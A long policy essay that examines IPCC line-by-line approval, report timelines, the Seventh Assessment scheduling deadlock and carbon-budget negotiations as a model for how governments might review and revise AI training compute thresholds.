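Consensus includes only the governments that are present. In Interlaken, delegates worked around the clock from Friday and finished on Sunday evening, 49 hours late. Most delegates from developing countries had left by Saturday night, many because they could not change their travel plans. On Sunday the Brazilian delegate said he had to leave, which left no delegates from South America. The African delegates had already gone. Those who remained agreed informally not to change the text unless they had to.

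The authors changed "regions" back to "countries" in a passage on finance after China asked why the wording had changed. One author answered that they were "as depleted as delegates" and could not remember the reason.

Governments participate unevenly even when all of them are present. Hughes used the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's records to count interventions at the three working group approvals of the Sixth Assessment. About 30 governments did most of the talking, and India, Saudi Arabia, the United States, and the European Union and its members accounted for 59 per cent of the recorded interventions. Many countries send only one delegate, who cannot sit in a contact group and the plenary at the same time. The Bulletin reports that no single delegation dominated in Interlaken, and quotes a veteran participant who thought the session was slow because it was rigorous.

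The plenary would hardly slow down a threshold review. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a compute limit would be less than 3 per cent too high after nine days of argument. The imbalance between delegations is a more serious problem. The United States and China could fill a delegation with people who understand AI training, while a country without a large AI industry might send one official from a telecommunications ministry. That official might well have left before the plenary discussed the limit.

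### Do governments own what they approve?

The IPCC's defenders say line-by-line approval is worth the difficulty because governments that have agreed to every sentence cannot easily disown the result. Pachauri told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had "full ownership" of the Fourth Assessment.

Kenny and Geese (2025), in *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas*, tested how well British members of parliament and the public knew one approved finding. The 2022 mitigation summary stated that global emissions would have to peak "at the latest before 2025" to keep warming to 1.5 °C, and newspapers and broadcasters reported this widely. In the autumn of 2023 a polling company asked 100 MPs to choose the required peak date from six options between 2025 and 2050. Just under 15 per cent chose 2025, slightly below the roughly 17 per cent expected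 from random guessing. Labour members did better than Conservatives, at 27 per cent against 8.5, and the British public did about as well as the MPs overall.

The poll is strong evidence that approval by a government does not spread knowledge through its legislature. It is weaker evidence about ownership, because it left out both the officials who attend approval sessions and ministers, who are not allowed to express views other than government policy. It also covered only one finding, and a member who got the date wrong might still have favoured rapid cuts.

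McGrath (2022), in *Climate change*, a BBC report, quoted scientists involved in the assessment who said that many people had misread the finding. Although governments had approved it word by word, its date implied that emissions could go on rising for three more years, when in fact they had to fall immediately.

Ownership can also mean, more narrowly, that a government will not dispute an approved statement in other negotiations. The record on this is mixed. The United States approved the summary of the 2018 special report on 1.5 °C but had the minutes record that this was not an endorsement of all its findings. Yet the Berlin dispute suggests that approval does bind governments to some degree, since they would not have argued for three days over a few charts they expected to be able to ignore. De Pryck adds that campaigners now cite the summaries in court. Approval seems to make it more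 awkward for a government to contradict the text, even if no one in its own country has read it.

Delegates' acceptance of a sentence at four in the morning may be enough for a climate summary, but it does not commit their governments to stopping a training run. Governments would have to enforce a compute limit against their own companies.

### One number on the screen

Delegates have several ways of dealing with a number they dislike, and they used most of them in Berlin. One is to make the number vaguer. The draft stated that more than half of all carbon dioxide emitted since 1750, about 1,100 of 2,000 billion tonnes, dated from the last 40 years. China questioned the high confidence attached to this, and the approved text has "about half" and no tonnages. Norway and Belgium had "about" added before a concentration of 650 parts per million so that it would not be read as an exact threshold.

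Delegates can also keep a disputed number and add others beside it. Several developing countries wanted to delete the finding that, in scenarios likely to keep warming below 2 °C, emissions in 2050 are 40 to 70 per cent lower than in 2010. They called it prescriptive, but it stayed in alongside similar figures for less demanding scenarios. In Interlaken, delegates argued over whether to describe past warming as 1.1 °C or 1.09 °C, and the approved summary gives 1.1 °C in a headline and 1.09 °C in the paragraph below. The carbon-budget passage on cumulative emissions in the 2013 summary nearly doubled in length. As a last resort, delegates can drop the number, as they did in Berlin with a footnote on how far ending fossil-fuel subsidies would cut emissions.

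None of this helps with a compute limit. A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP cannot tell whether a limit of "about 10^24" forbids it. A range has the same problem. If the text sets two limits, one for each camp, a developer who has to obey both must stay under the lower one. If delegates delete the new number, the old one stays in force.

Suppose a plenary meets two years after governments set a limit of 10^25 FLOP. The delegates are reviewing a sentence that gives the eight-month halving time and its confidence interval. It would probably pass in some form. One government might get a clause added about studies that credit much of the gain to growing compute budgets, and another might get a warning that companies may be making faster progress than they publish. The next line gives the new limit, and the highest value that fits the interval is about twelve times the lowest.

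At this point the authors lose most of their power. Their authority in a climate plenary comes from being able to cite a chapter, and no chapter could establish the right compute limit. They could reject a statement that leaving the limit at 10^25 would hold capability constant, because the chapters would contradict it. But they would have no grounds for preferring 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^24, since both fit the evidence.

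Deadlock would also favour the objectors. In Berlin, the figures were left out because governments could not agree on them, which was what the objectors wanted. If governments could not agree on a new compute limit, the old one would stay in place, so a government that opposed tightening would only have to keep objecting. At an eight-month halving time, every six months of deadlock would leave the limit too high by a further factor of about 1.7. Recording the objection in a footnote would let the other governments go ahead, but the country named in it might be the one with the largest data centres.

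A treaty could reverse the default, so that the limit fell automatically, at a rate set by the latest approved halving time, unless governments agreed by consensus on a different number. Those who wanted a looser limit would then have to persuade everyone else. The authors would also regain their power to refuse changes, because the halving time is an empirical estimate that the chapters would contain. But delegates would know exactly how a change to that sentence would affect the limit. Changing "8 months" to "9 months" would raise the limit after two years by 26 per cent, and governments would fight over the halving time as they had fought over the income groups. If they deleted it, the treaty would need a rule for which earlier estimate applied.

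## The special report on 1.5 °C and how fast the IPCC can work

An approval plenary takes about a week, but the work leading up to it takes years. Even with a deadline, the IPCC's special report on 1.5 °C of global warming took 34 months from request to approval, and its authors did not meet until almost 15 months in. A threshold review could avoid much of that delay, but it would probably still be too slow to keep a fixed compute limit close to its intended level.

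### From Paris to Incheon

The request for the special report came from the Paris conference of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the treaty under which governments negotiate on climate. Governments had just agreed to pursue a limit of 1.5 °C without knowing much about what it would take or what harm it would avoid. Their decision, printed in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-first session* (2016), invited the IPCC to deliver the report in 2018, when governments were due to take stock of their collective efforts.

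| Date | Step | Months since the request |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Governments request the report in Paris | 0 |
| 11–13 April 2016 | The Panel accepts the task in Nairobi | 4 |
| 15–18 August 2016 | A scoping meeting in Geneva drafts the outline | 8 |
| 20 October 2016 | The Panel adopts the outline in Bangkok | 10 |
| 31 October–11 December 2016 | Governments and observers nominate authors | 12 |
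| 29 January 2017 | Bureau members select the authors | 14 |
| 6–12 March 2017 | The authors meet for the first time, in Brazil | 15 |
| 31 July–24 September 2017 | Experts review the first draft | 21 |
| 5 January–25 February 2018 | Experts and governments review the second draft | 26 |
| 4 June–29 July 2018 | Governments comment on the final draft of the summary | 32 |
| 1–6 October 2018 | Governments approve the summary in Incheon, South Korea | 34 |

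The dates from the call for authors to the last round of comments are the planned ones that Thelma Krug, then a vice-chair of the IPCC, presented in *Global warming of 1.5°C*. The approval session took place a week later than planned.

The team was small by IPCC standards. The IPCC (2018) counted 91 authors and review editors, helped by 133 contributing authors. They cited more than 6,000 works and received 42,001 review comments, about 60 per cent of them on the second draft.

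Going by these dates, the IPCC spent 15 months getting started, about five and a half months on formal review, roughly thirteen and a half months on writing and revising, and six days on approval.

### What could go faster

The IPCC spent most of the first 15 months waiting for meetings and choosing people. The Panel could not accept the task until its plenary in April, or adopt the outline until its plenary in October. Even for the four-day scoping meeting, Bureau members chose 86 participants from 589 nominees. The call for authors then lasted six weeks, the selection took another seven, and five more weeks passed before the first meeting.

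A threshold review could skip nearly all of this, because the question would be the same each time. A treaty could fix the outline once and appoint authors for several years. That would cut the process to about 19 months without losing any review comments.

There is less time to cut from the reviews. The IPCC's procedures normally require 14 weeks for the two earlier reviews and eight for the final government round, or 22 weeks in total. Krug's schedule allowed just over 23, and its joint review was already four days short of the eight-week minimum.

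Writing time could shrink more. The IPCC's *Outline of the Special Report on the impacts of global warming* (2016) allowed up to 225 pages on subjects from coral reefs to poverty, and a threshold review could be a fraction of that length. If the authors took one month for the first draft and one month after each of the three reviews, the whole process would take a little over nine months, including 22 weeks of review and a week of plenary. This is a guess, because no such body exists yet, and it assumes paid authors who can start at once.

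The IPCC also has a quicker document, the Technical Paper. The UNFCCC can request one with only the Bureau's agreement, without waiting for a plenary. Experts and governments comment together for at least four weeks, governments comment again for at least four more, and the authors finish the text in consultation with the Bureau. But a Technical Paper may use only material from existing IPCC reports, which would rule out the new measurements that a threshold review needs. The Panel also does not approve or accept it. A body for AI could easily drop the restriction on evidence, but adding line-by-line approval would bring back some of the delay.

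The IPCC's *Scoping Meeting Background Document* (2016) warned that the special report would put authors, and the researchers whose work they would assess, on a "very tight schedule". Researchers had to submit papers by October 2017 to have them considered in the second draft, and journals had to accept them by April 2018 for the final draft. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–6 October 2018* (2018) says that the timeline left important gaps, for example on how much carbon land and oceans absorb. It also reports that the authors had feared there would be too little literature to assess and were surprised by how much research the request for the report prompted.

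Some gaps became apparent only in the plenary. *Contentious issues at IPCC 1.5°C Report approval meeting* (Bose and Raman, 2018), written for the advocacy group Third World Network and based partly on unnamed sources, describes a dispute over the carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given level. The draft gave only the remaining budget. India and others also wanted the total, to show how much earlier emissions had used up. The authors eventually conceded that it was possible to calculate the total but said that their chapters had not done so. After overnight talks, the omission was acknowledged in a footnote to the summary. A government could face the same problem in a quick threshold review if it asked about a training method that the outline had left out.

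### The cities report and the full cycle

At the Nairobi meeting where it accepted the 1.5 °C task, the Panel also agreed to produce a special report on cities. That report is due in March 2027, almost eleven years later, because the Panel assigned it to the seventh assessment cycle and the sixth did not finish until March 2023. In the meantime, a 2018 conference in Edmonton brought together about 750 people and drew up a research agenda on cities. The 1.5 °C report, by contrast, owed much to lucky timing. The Panel had elected a new Bureau only two months before the Paris conference, so its programme for the cycle was still open.

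A full assessment takes longer than a special report and tends to finish late. In February 2015 the Panel decided to produce the Sixth Assessment Report, and in 2018 the IPCC expected to complete it in the first half of 2022. It finished the report in March 2023, just over eight years after the decision. Earlier assessments came out in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007 and 2014, so the gap between assessments has grown from five years to nine. Governments are still arguing over the timetable for the seventh.

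### "Welcomes the timely completion"

The 1.5 °C report reached governments in time for the UNFCCC's conference in Katowice, Poland, in December 2018. The approval session two months earlier was unusually hard. Bose and Raman say that delegates spent more than seven hours on two paragraphs about equity, partly because the United States feared that negotiators would use the wording in the treaty talks. A dispute over whether the summary should mention the Paris Agreement lasted through the final night, until the co-chairs invoked the IPCC's rules for cases without consensus. The record includes reservations from Saudi Arabia and Egypt and the United States' refusal to endorse the findings, but no government stopped the approval.

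Almost 200 countries were negotiating in Katowice, and most of those that spoke wanted to "welcome" the report. At the end of the first week, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused and offered only to "note" it. The US State Department said welcoming the report "would denote endorsement", in a statement quoted in *200 countries in climate summit ‘welcome’ scientific report*. Because the technical session needed consensus, it ended without a decision, which postponed the matter to the following June.

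Carbon Brief's *COP24* (2018) quotes the Saudi negotiator Ayman Shasly, who objected to "scientific gaps [and] knowledge gaps" in the report. His government had raised the same complaint on the first afternoon in Incheon. Delegates there settled it by adding a sentence saying that the summary identified such gaps, but Saudi Arabia reopened the argument at COP24.

The full conference reached a compromise a week later. In its decision, published in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-fourth session* (2019), the conference thanked the IPCC for a report "reflecting the best available science", welcomed its "timely completion" and invited governments to use the information in it. According to C2ES (2018), an American climate policy institute, negotiators removed a passage that summarised the main findings.

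The matter came up again in Bonn in June 2019. Climate Home News' *UN report on 1.5C blocked from climate talks after Saudi Arabia disputes science* reports that a small group of countries refused to discuss how the findings might inform policy. The UNFCCC's five paragraphs of conclusions, *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Special Report on Global Warming of 1.5°C* (2019), again thank the IPCC and declare the work on this agenda item complete, but mention none of the findings. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–27 June 2019* (2019) notes that many had hoped for a substantive discussion.

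Governments that accept a report in the Panel do not agree to act on it, or even to repeat its conclusions in a treaty body. Because the UNFCCC also works by consensus, each government had a second veto there, and objections from four were enough. This did not stop other governments from acting on the report at home, but a compute limit needs joint action. If a treaty required its members to welcome an efficiency estimate before the limit could change, a few governments could approve the estimate in the panel and then block it in the treaty body.

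If a limit followed the approved estimate automatically, governments would not need a second vote, but they might be less willing to approve the estimate. The United States probably allowed the summary to pass in Incheon because approval committed it to so little. It later refused even to welcome the finished report, so it would hardly have approved a text that bound it.

### What 34 months would do to a compute limit

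The next table is illustrative and does not come from a published study. It calculates 2^(t/h) for three possible halving times, and each entry is the factor by which an unchanged limit would be too high.

| Time between revisions | h = 12 months | h = 8 months | h = 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 2 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 34 months, as for the 1.5 °C report | 7 | 19 | 360 |
| Seven years, a full cycle | 128 | 1,450 | 2.1 million |

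The last entry shows why a fast trend shouldn't be extended too far. It implies that a single Nvidia A100 chip could do the work of a 10^25 FLOP run in a little over four hours, which is hard to believe. The middle row covers a shorter period and is more plausible. Even at the slowest of the three rates, a review that took as long as the 1.5 °C report would leave the limit seven times too high. The table doesn't establish which halving time the evidence supports.

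These factors also assume the evidence is current on the day of approval. Under the IPCC's deadlines, most of the newest papers in the 1.5 °C report had been submitted at least a year before approval. A limit based on year-old measurements would start out too high by the factors in the table's top row, unless the authors projected the trend forward.

A second measure of pace comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's tasks are mostly in software. If that rate of doubling held, horizons would grow tenfold in a year and about 700-fold in 34 months.

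Using 3.6 months as the halving time in the formula would be a mistake, because time horizons measure capability, which rises for several reasons. Developers find better algorithms, spend more on training, and let models compute for longer on each task. A threshold already deals with larger training runs, because they are more likely to cross it. Only gains made without more training compute loosen the limit.

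A simple model shows why the time horizon cannot settle the halving time. Let d be the doubling time of the horizon and c the doubling time of the compute used in training. Assume that the horizon grows as some power, a, of training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Then

1/d = a × (1/c + 1/h)

If training compute doubles every six months, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months fits equally well with a halving time of 8 months if *a* is about 0.95, or 4 months if *a* is about 0.67. Choosing between them would require measuring *a* separately, by training models of different sizes with the same algorithms.

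METR's figure is more useful for judging how quickly a description of AI would go out of date. A threshold review would have to describe for governments what models just under the limit can do. In 2018, four months passed between the final government draft and approval. At METR's rate, time horizons would more than double in four months, so the authors would be defending a description that no longer fitted the best models.

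### Staying within a factor of two

Governments would need to replace a fixed limit once every halving time to keep it from becoming more than double what it should be. That is every 12, 8 or 4 months at the three rates in the table. Heim and Koessler suggest reviewing the limit at least every couple of months, which would be often enough for all three.

Governments could double the interval between revisions by setting the limit at half its intended level. The limit would then be correct after one halving time and twice too high after two, so with an eight-month halving time it would need replacing every 16 months. But for the first eight months it would cover runs that nobody meant to restrict, which is tolerable for a reporting rule and harder to defend for a prohibition.

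A limit that falls automatically between reviews would work better, because reviewers would need to correct only the error in the rate. Suppose the treaty assumes a halving time of 8 months, an estimate with a confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If the true figure is 4.5 months, the limit falls too slowly and is twice as high as it should be after about 10 months. If it is 14.3 months, the limit falls too fast and is half what it should be after about 18 months. To keep the limit within a factor of two of its proper level in both cases, governments would have to correct the schedule about every 10 months.

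Even with this help, a special report every 34 months would be too slow. By the time each report was finished, the limit could be ten times too high or nearly four times too low. The nine-month review sketched above would be barely fast enough, provided each round began as soon as the last one ended and every plenary reached agreement.

All of this assumes steady progress. If researchers published a method that cut the compute needed for training fivefold, the limit would immediately be five times too high, and even a nine-month review would be slow. Two four-week rounds of comments, as the IPCC uses for a Technical Paper, could produce a corrected estimate in perhaps three months, but governments would have to let that estimate change the limit without approving its text.

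## The dispute over the Seventh Assessment timetable

Between January 2024 and October 2026, governments failed at six consecutive sessions to agree when the IPCC should publish the three working group reports of its Seventh Assessment. The authors are writing the reports anyway. The competing schedules differ by at most about ten months, but that difference determines whether two of the reports appear before or after a major round of climate talks in late 2028. Governments could also disagree over the timing of a review of compute thresholds, and the limit would grow looser while they argued.

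### Six sessions without a date

The date matters because of the global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's five-yearly review of countries' collective progress, which guides their next targets. The first ended in 2023 and drew on the Sixth Assessment. The second will end at the COP33 climate conference in late 2028, and its technical phase closes that June.

In Istanbul in January 2024, governments agreed to publish the final Synthesis Report in 2029 but could not agree on dates for the three reports it will draw on. They tried again in Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima, Bangkok and Addis Ababa. Work continued because the Panel took its other decisions separately. In Hangzhou, for instance, it approved the outlines and allowed author nominations to begin without agreeing on a timetable. In Lima, delegates received a compromise proposal with longer timelines, but Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *63rd Session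 of the IPCC (IPCC-63)* (2025) records that neither side changed its position.

The IPCC's Bangkok session in March 2026 began with a fight over the agenda, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026). The chair, Jim Skea, had left the timetable off because he saw no flexibility among governments, but Saudi Arabia, India, China, Russia and others insisted on adding it. Many European governments would have preferred to prepare for a decision in October, and several delegations had come without a mandate to negotiate. Only 106 of the 195 member countries attended. Antigua and Barbuda said many absent island states would have spoken had they known the subject would come up.

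Delegates added the item but could not agree even on how to prepare for the next session. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Brazil backed a task group, which Belgium, Chile, Panama and others rejected. When Skea removed the task group from the text, India, Libya and Bahrain objected. He closed the item without a decision. Winston Chow, a co-chair of Working Group II, had told the governments that scientists were waiting to learn their schedule.

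### The case for 2028 and the case for more time

Many developed countries, the Alliance of Small Island States and the Least Developed Countries group want all three reports in 2028 (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). The Netherlands argued in Bangkok that reports published after the stocktake would be much less relevant to policy. The Cook Islands, with support from more than a dozen countries, said the schedule proposed by the working groups' co-chairs left enough time for review. Hungary added that longer deadlines do not make the process more inclusive. Without the reports, governments might plan the next phase of climate action with no agreed view on questions such as how far some warming is reversible (Varadhan, 2026, *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review*). A Pacific island envoy quoted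 in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa session called it a "travesty that a handful of countries continue to delay the IPCC's reports".

India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal supporters of a later schedule. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) sets out their reasons. India spoke of "profound concerns over the meaningful participation of developing countries' scientific communities". Saudi Arabia objected to overlapping reviews, closely spaced approval sessions and clashes with the treaty talks, all of which strain governments with few staff. Russia wanted more time for authors and reviewers, and saw little risk that a longer schedule would drive authors away or leave the literature out of date. In Bangkok, Kenya said authors needed time to absorb comments and asked that reviews not run back to back.

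India also objects to using the stocktake as a deadline. It says the IPCC exists to inform the world about climate change in general, not to serve one treaty process. In Bangkok, it added that rushing now would not fix the mismatch between the IPCC and stocktake calendars, because no working group report from the next cycle could be ready for the 2033 stocktake.

The concern about capacity is reasonable, since many countries send a single delegate to approval sessions and the fastest schedule would hold three of them within five months. But capacity alone doesn't explain who is on which side. Island states with tiny delegations want the reports early, while Saudi Arabia and India, which want them late, are among the most active governments in plenaries. An oil exporter has an obvious interest in keeping new findings on mitigation out of the stocktake, but the Saudi motive cannot be established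 from the record, and this would be an odd explanation for Kenya's position. The poorest countries are split too. Burundi, Guinea and Tanzania, all on the UN's list of least developed countries, sided with India and Saudi Arabia over the task group.

### Four options and a partial budget

In Addis Ababa in October 2026, a contact group came up with seven schedules and reduced them to four.

| Option | Working Group I (physical science) | Working Group II (impacts and adaptation) | Working Group III (mitigation) | Reports out by the end of 2028 |
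|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | 3 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | 2 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | 1 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | 3 |

All four schedules put the physical science report in the spring of 2028, so the dispute is over when to release the reports on impacts and mitigation, the subjects closest to what countries might have to do or pay for. No second report would be ready before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June under any of the schedules. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed finishing all three reports by April 2028, but that was no longer realistic, and the countries that wanted early reports had already lost part of what they asked for.

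Skea suspended the session on the Friday evening. He said in a statement that the talks had run past their closing time and that many delegates from vulnerable countries had already left (Ligaiula, 2026, *Chair Skea warns against excluding vulnerable nations from IPCC decisions*).

Governments had also failed to agree on a budget. How many meetings the IPCC must pay for depends on when the reports are due, so some countries rejected budget proposals that seemed to favour a particular timetable. Saudi Arabia had warned in March that putting off the timetable could delay the budget. *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) describes an open letter about both problems, published in November by scientists working on the reports. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate quoted in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the resumed talks, said that without an approved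 budget the secretariat is not allowed to spend even the money it has. Without one, author meetings would have stopped at the end of the year.

The session resumed online on 1 December and ended early on 4 December with a partial budget for 2027. Skea called it a "severe compromise". The IPCC announced that work on all its planned reports could continue, but Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, called the announcement "misleading" because the work would go on "under very difficult conditions". Carbon Brief had heard that the agreement covers work only up to the next session.

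Governments again deferred the decision on the timetable, to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said in April that all the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted a later schedule have got one without the Panel agreeing to it.

Few African governments took part in that decision. Hamid Abakar Souleymane, a negotiator from Chad, told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten had managed to. More than 30 had written to the secretariat beforehand about unreliable electricity and internet connections, time differences and a lack of suitable facilities. Kenya had argued in Bangkok that virtual formats would entrench inequity, while France wanted to explore them to save money. If the IPCC has less money, it will have to hold more meetings online, which will make it harder for these countries to object.

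### The absence of the United States

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to withdraw "as soon as possible" from 66 organisations and treaties, including the IPCC and the UN climate convention (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). For UN bodies, the order defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits, but it lists the IPCC as a non-UN organisation.

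The IPCC has no formal exit procedure, so the practical change in US participation matters more. *The IPCC said humans cause climate change* (Harvey and Schonhardt, 2026) dates that change to February 2025, when the US administration kept its delegation away from Hangzhou, including Katherine Calvin, a federal scientist who co-chairs Working Group III. It also stopped paying. Calvin still presented her group's progress report in Bangkok a year later, so an American is helping to lead the mitigation assessment while her government stays away.

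The United States gave the IPCC about $1.8 million in 2024, nearly five times as much as Germany, the next largest donor. That is about a fifth of the roughly $9 million annual budget reported in e-mc2.gr's *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. The IPCC was already spending more than it received in 2024, so the American withdrawal worsened an existing shortfall. South Korea has promised to double its contribution and Sweden to raise its own by 150 per cent. Even so, the secretariat projected in March that the reserves would run out by the end of 2028 if nothing changed.

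The effect on the IPCC's authority is harder to judge. Harvey and Schonhardt think the US government is unlikely to send its usual team to approve the summaries. If it doesn't, it would find the summaries easier to disown. Robert Kopp, a lead author of the last assessment, suggested this may not matter much, since the administration won't negotiate on climate anyway.

It would matter a great deal if the United States stayed out of an agreement on compute limits. Several of the largest AI developers are American, and a limit approved by every other government would not cover their training runs in the United States. A government can avoid such a limit by staying out of the agreement, so it doesn't need a veto.

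### Delay as a veto

A government that wants to keep a finding out of a summary has to object in front of authors who can cite a chapter against it. Objections to a date face no such check, because no chapter can establish the right month for publication. Without disputing any findings, a government can keep them from affecting the decision they were meant to inform by withholding consent to the date until that decision has passed. In a body that works by consensus, any member can do this, whether it means to block the findings or only wants more time to read them.

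During an argument in Bangkok over whether the minutes should record how many countries had supported each position, India said the number did not matter because the IPCC works by consensus. India and Saudi Arabia want to require consensus for every decision, including procedural ones. The Netherlands opposed any wider requirement for consensus, saying it would hamper decision-making.

Both sides have blocked proposals, but the side that wants a later timetable gains more from a stalemate because each postponement rules out early dates.

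Delaying a climate report has the most effect when it makes the report miss an outside deadline, such as the stocktake. A fixed compute limit grows looser every month, so a delay at any time would weaken it. The mitigation report would come out ten months later under Option 3 than under Option 1. With an eight-month halving time, a delay of that length would leave a fixed limit about 2.4 times too high. If governments left a limit unchanged for the 35 months from the Istanbul session to the December meeting, it would be about 21 times too high.

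The governments with most to gain from a delay would be those whose companies train models close to the limit. They could argue that smaller countries need more time to study the evidence, and this would often be true, so the request would be hard to refuse. But if the limit fell automatically between reviews, a government that thought it was falling too fast would want a prompt review, and one that favoured strict limits could ask for more time.

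### Fixed dates and the budget

A treaty could set the review dates in advance, but the IPCC's experience suggests that dates alone would not be enough. The Paris Agreement sets the interval between stocktakes, but it does not bind the IPCC, a separate body. In 2017 the Panel considered shortening its cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with an update halfway, or keeping seven-year cycles and writing special reports for each stocktake, but its task group deadlocked. A threshold treaty must therefore bind the panel that does the review to the date, as well as the governments waiting for it.

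The Panel has also missed a deadline in its own rules, without consequences. The rules require it to review its principles and procedures at least every five years, but it postponed the review scheduled for 2020 because of the pandemic. In Bangkok, governments could not agree on the review's scope and decided to consider it at future sessions "as appropriate". Colombia suggested recording that the review was over and would come up again in 2031, but Saudi Arabia objected that it had only just begun.

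Fixed dates would still be worth having. A government that wanted a delay would have to break a rule, whereas now it can simply withhold agreement. Small delegations could also plan their work years ahead. But a government could still hold up the work by refusing to approve the money for the authors' meetings. To prevent this, a treaty could let the secretariat keep spending at the last approved level until governments agreed on a new budget.

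A threshold body would also need a dependable income. The Netherlands has suggested that contributions to the IPCC be guided by the UN's scale of assessments, which takes account of what countries can afford. Governments could still refuse to pay, so a threshold body should hold enough in reserve to complete at least one review.

Even then, delegates could argue over the agenda or refuse to approve the result. A voting rule could let them override a single objection. If the limit fell automatically at an assumed rate, governments would also gain less from delay, because withholding money from the review would only prevent it from correcting the error in that rate.

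## How climate assessments fed into binding numbers

An IPCC assessment cannot set a limit, even if it appears on time, because the IPCC's rules do not let its authors recommend one. Governments make that choice elsewhere, usually in the UNFCCC. They have chosen three numbers informed by IPCC reports: the carbon budget, the Paris temperature goal and the factors for comparing greenhouse gases. Only the factors became mandatory for every country, and some of them took nine years to move from an IPCC report into the treaty rules.

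### The rule against prescribing

Under the second paragraph of the IPCC's principles, reports "should be neutral with respect to policy" but may still deal objectively with the scientific, technical and socio-economic factors relevant to applying particular policies. The IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval and Publication* (2013) define a Summary for Policymakers as "policy-relevant but policy-neutral". The better-known phrase "not policy-prescriptive" comes from public statements such as IPCC (2010).

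None of these texts lists forbidden wording. In practice, authors may state how far emissions would have to fall to limit warming to a given level, but not that governments should choose that level.

The IPCC's work originally included formulating policy responses, which was Working Group III's job in the first assessment, finished in 1990. *A New Assessment Cycle*, a study of how the IPCC plans its reports, recounts that this job passed to a new negotiating committee when the UN General Assembly opened talks on a climate treaty. The IPCC continued to give scientific and technical advice. In 1991 the Panel drew up principles for its work, partly to insulate the assessments from the negotiations.

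### The carbon budget

Until 2007, IPCC reports treated climate policy mainly as stabilising atmospheric concentrations of greenhouse gases. Governments would pick a concentration, and models would calculate the cheapest path to it. *Changing climate change* (Lahn, 2020) uses drafts, review comments and interviews to trace how the Fifth Assessment gave prominence to the carbon budget, a cap on total carbon dioxide emissions.

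This total is useful because two effects roughly cancel out. Each extra tonne of carbon dioxide in the air traps a little less heat than the one before, because the gas already there absorbs much of the radiation at the same wavelengths. But the oceans also absorb less of each extra tonne as they warm and fill with carbon, so more of it stays in the air. By chance, the result is that each tonne emitted adds about the same warming, whenever that happens. If E is the total emitted so far and k is the warming per unit, then

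warming ≈ k × E

and the budget for a warming limit L is L/k. Once the budget is gone, net emissions have to be zero.

Two papers in *Nature* estimated the carbon budget in April 2009. When scientists presented them to treaty negotiators that year, the negotiators replied that the findings would first have to "go through the IPCC process". That process took until September 2013, about four and a half years after the papers were published.

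Several governments had asked what it would take to stay below particular temperatures, though none had asked for a carbon budget. The scientists writing the chapter on long-term climate change wanted something new to tell them, and some had worked on the budget studies. Lahn found that several of the scientists who developed the budget idea openly wanted to change how governments set targets. Others disagreed, including Ken Caldeira, who had helped establish the link between total emissions and warming. He thought that calling some emissions "allowable" would encourage politicians to leave the problem to their successors.

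The chapter's authors expected some governments to object, based on review comments and rumours, so they backed each sentence with many references. During the approval session in Stockholm, they stayed in touch with colleagues elsewhere who could compile new model results whenever a delegate asked for them.

The objections came mainly from large developing countries, among which Lahn names China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–26 September 2013* (2013) adds India, which joined China and Saudi Arabia in questioning whether the relation was linear. China wanted to call the two quantities "positively correlated". Critics also complained that a figure showing the relation focused only on carbon dioxide.

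The draft gave a single budget, which required total emissions to stay below 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon for warming from carbon dioxide alone to be likely to stay below 2 °C. The United States warned against language that readers could take as prescriptive, and it joined China and Saudi Arabia in wanting to replace "target" with "level" or "range". An informal group then replaced the single budget with three. The last column below shows the value of k implied by each budget, calculated by dividing 2 °C by the budget.

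| Chance of staying below 2 °C | Budget since 1861–1880, in billion tonnes of carbon | Implied warming per 1,000 billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| More than 33% | 1,560 | 1.3 °C |
| More than 50% | 1,210 | 1.7 °C |
| More than 66% | 1,000 | 2.0 °C |

Some delegates considered this more policy-neutral. The original figure stayed, but a government that wanted a higher limit could now cite one 56 per cent higher from the same sentence. Choosing between the figures means deciding how much risk to accept, a decision the draft had already made by using the word "likely".

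The section on cumulative emissions was the last part of the summary to pass. Talks on it ran into the early hours of the final day, and the objectors gave way as the press conference approached. The approved *Summary for Policymakers* (Alexander, Allen and colleagues, 2013) still describes the relation between cumulative emissions and warming as approximately linear.

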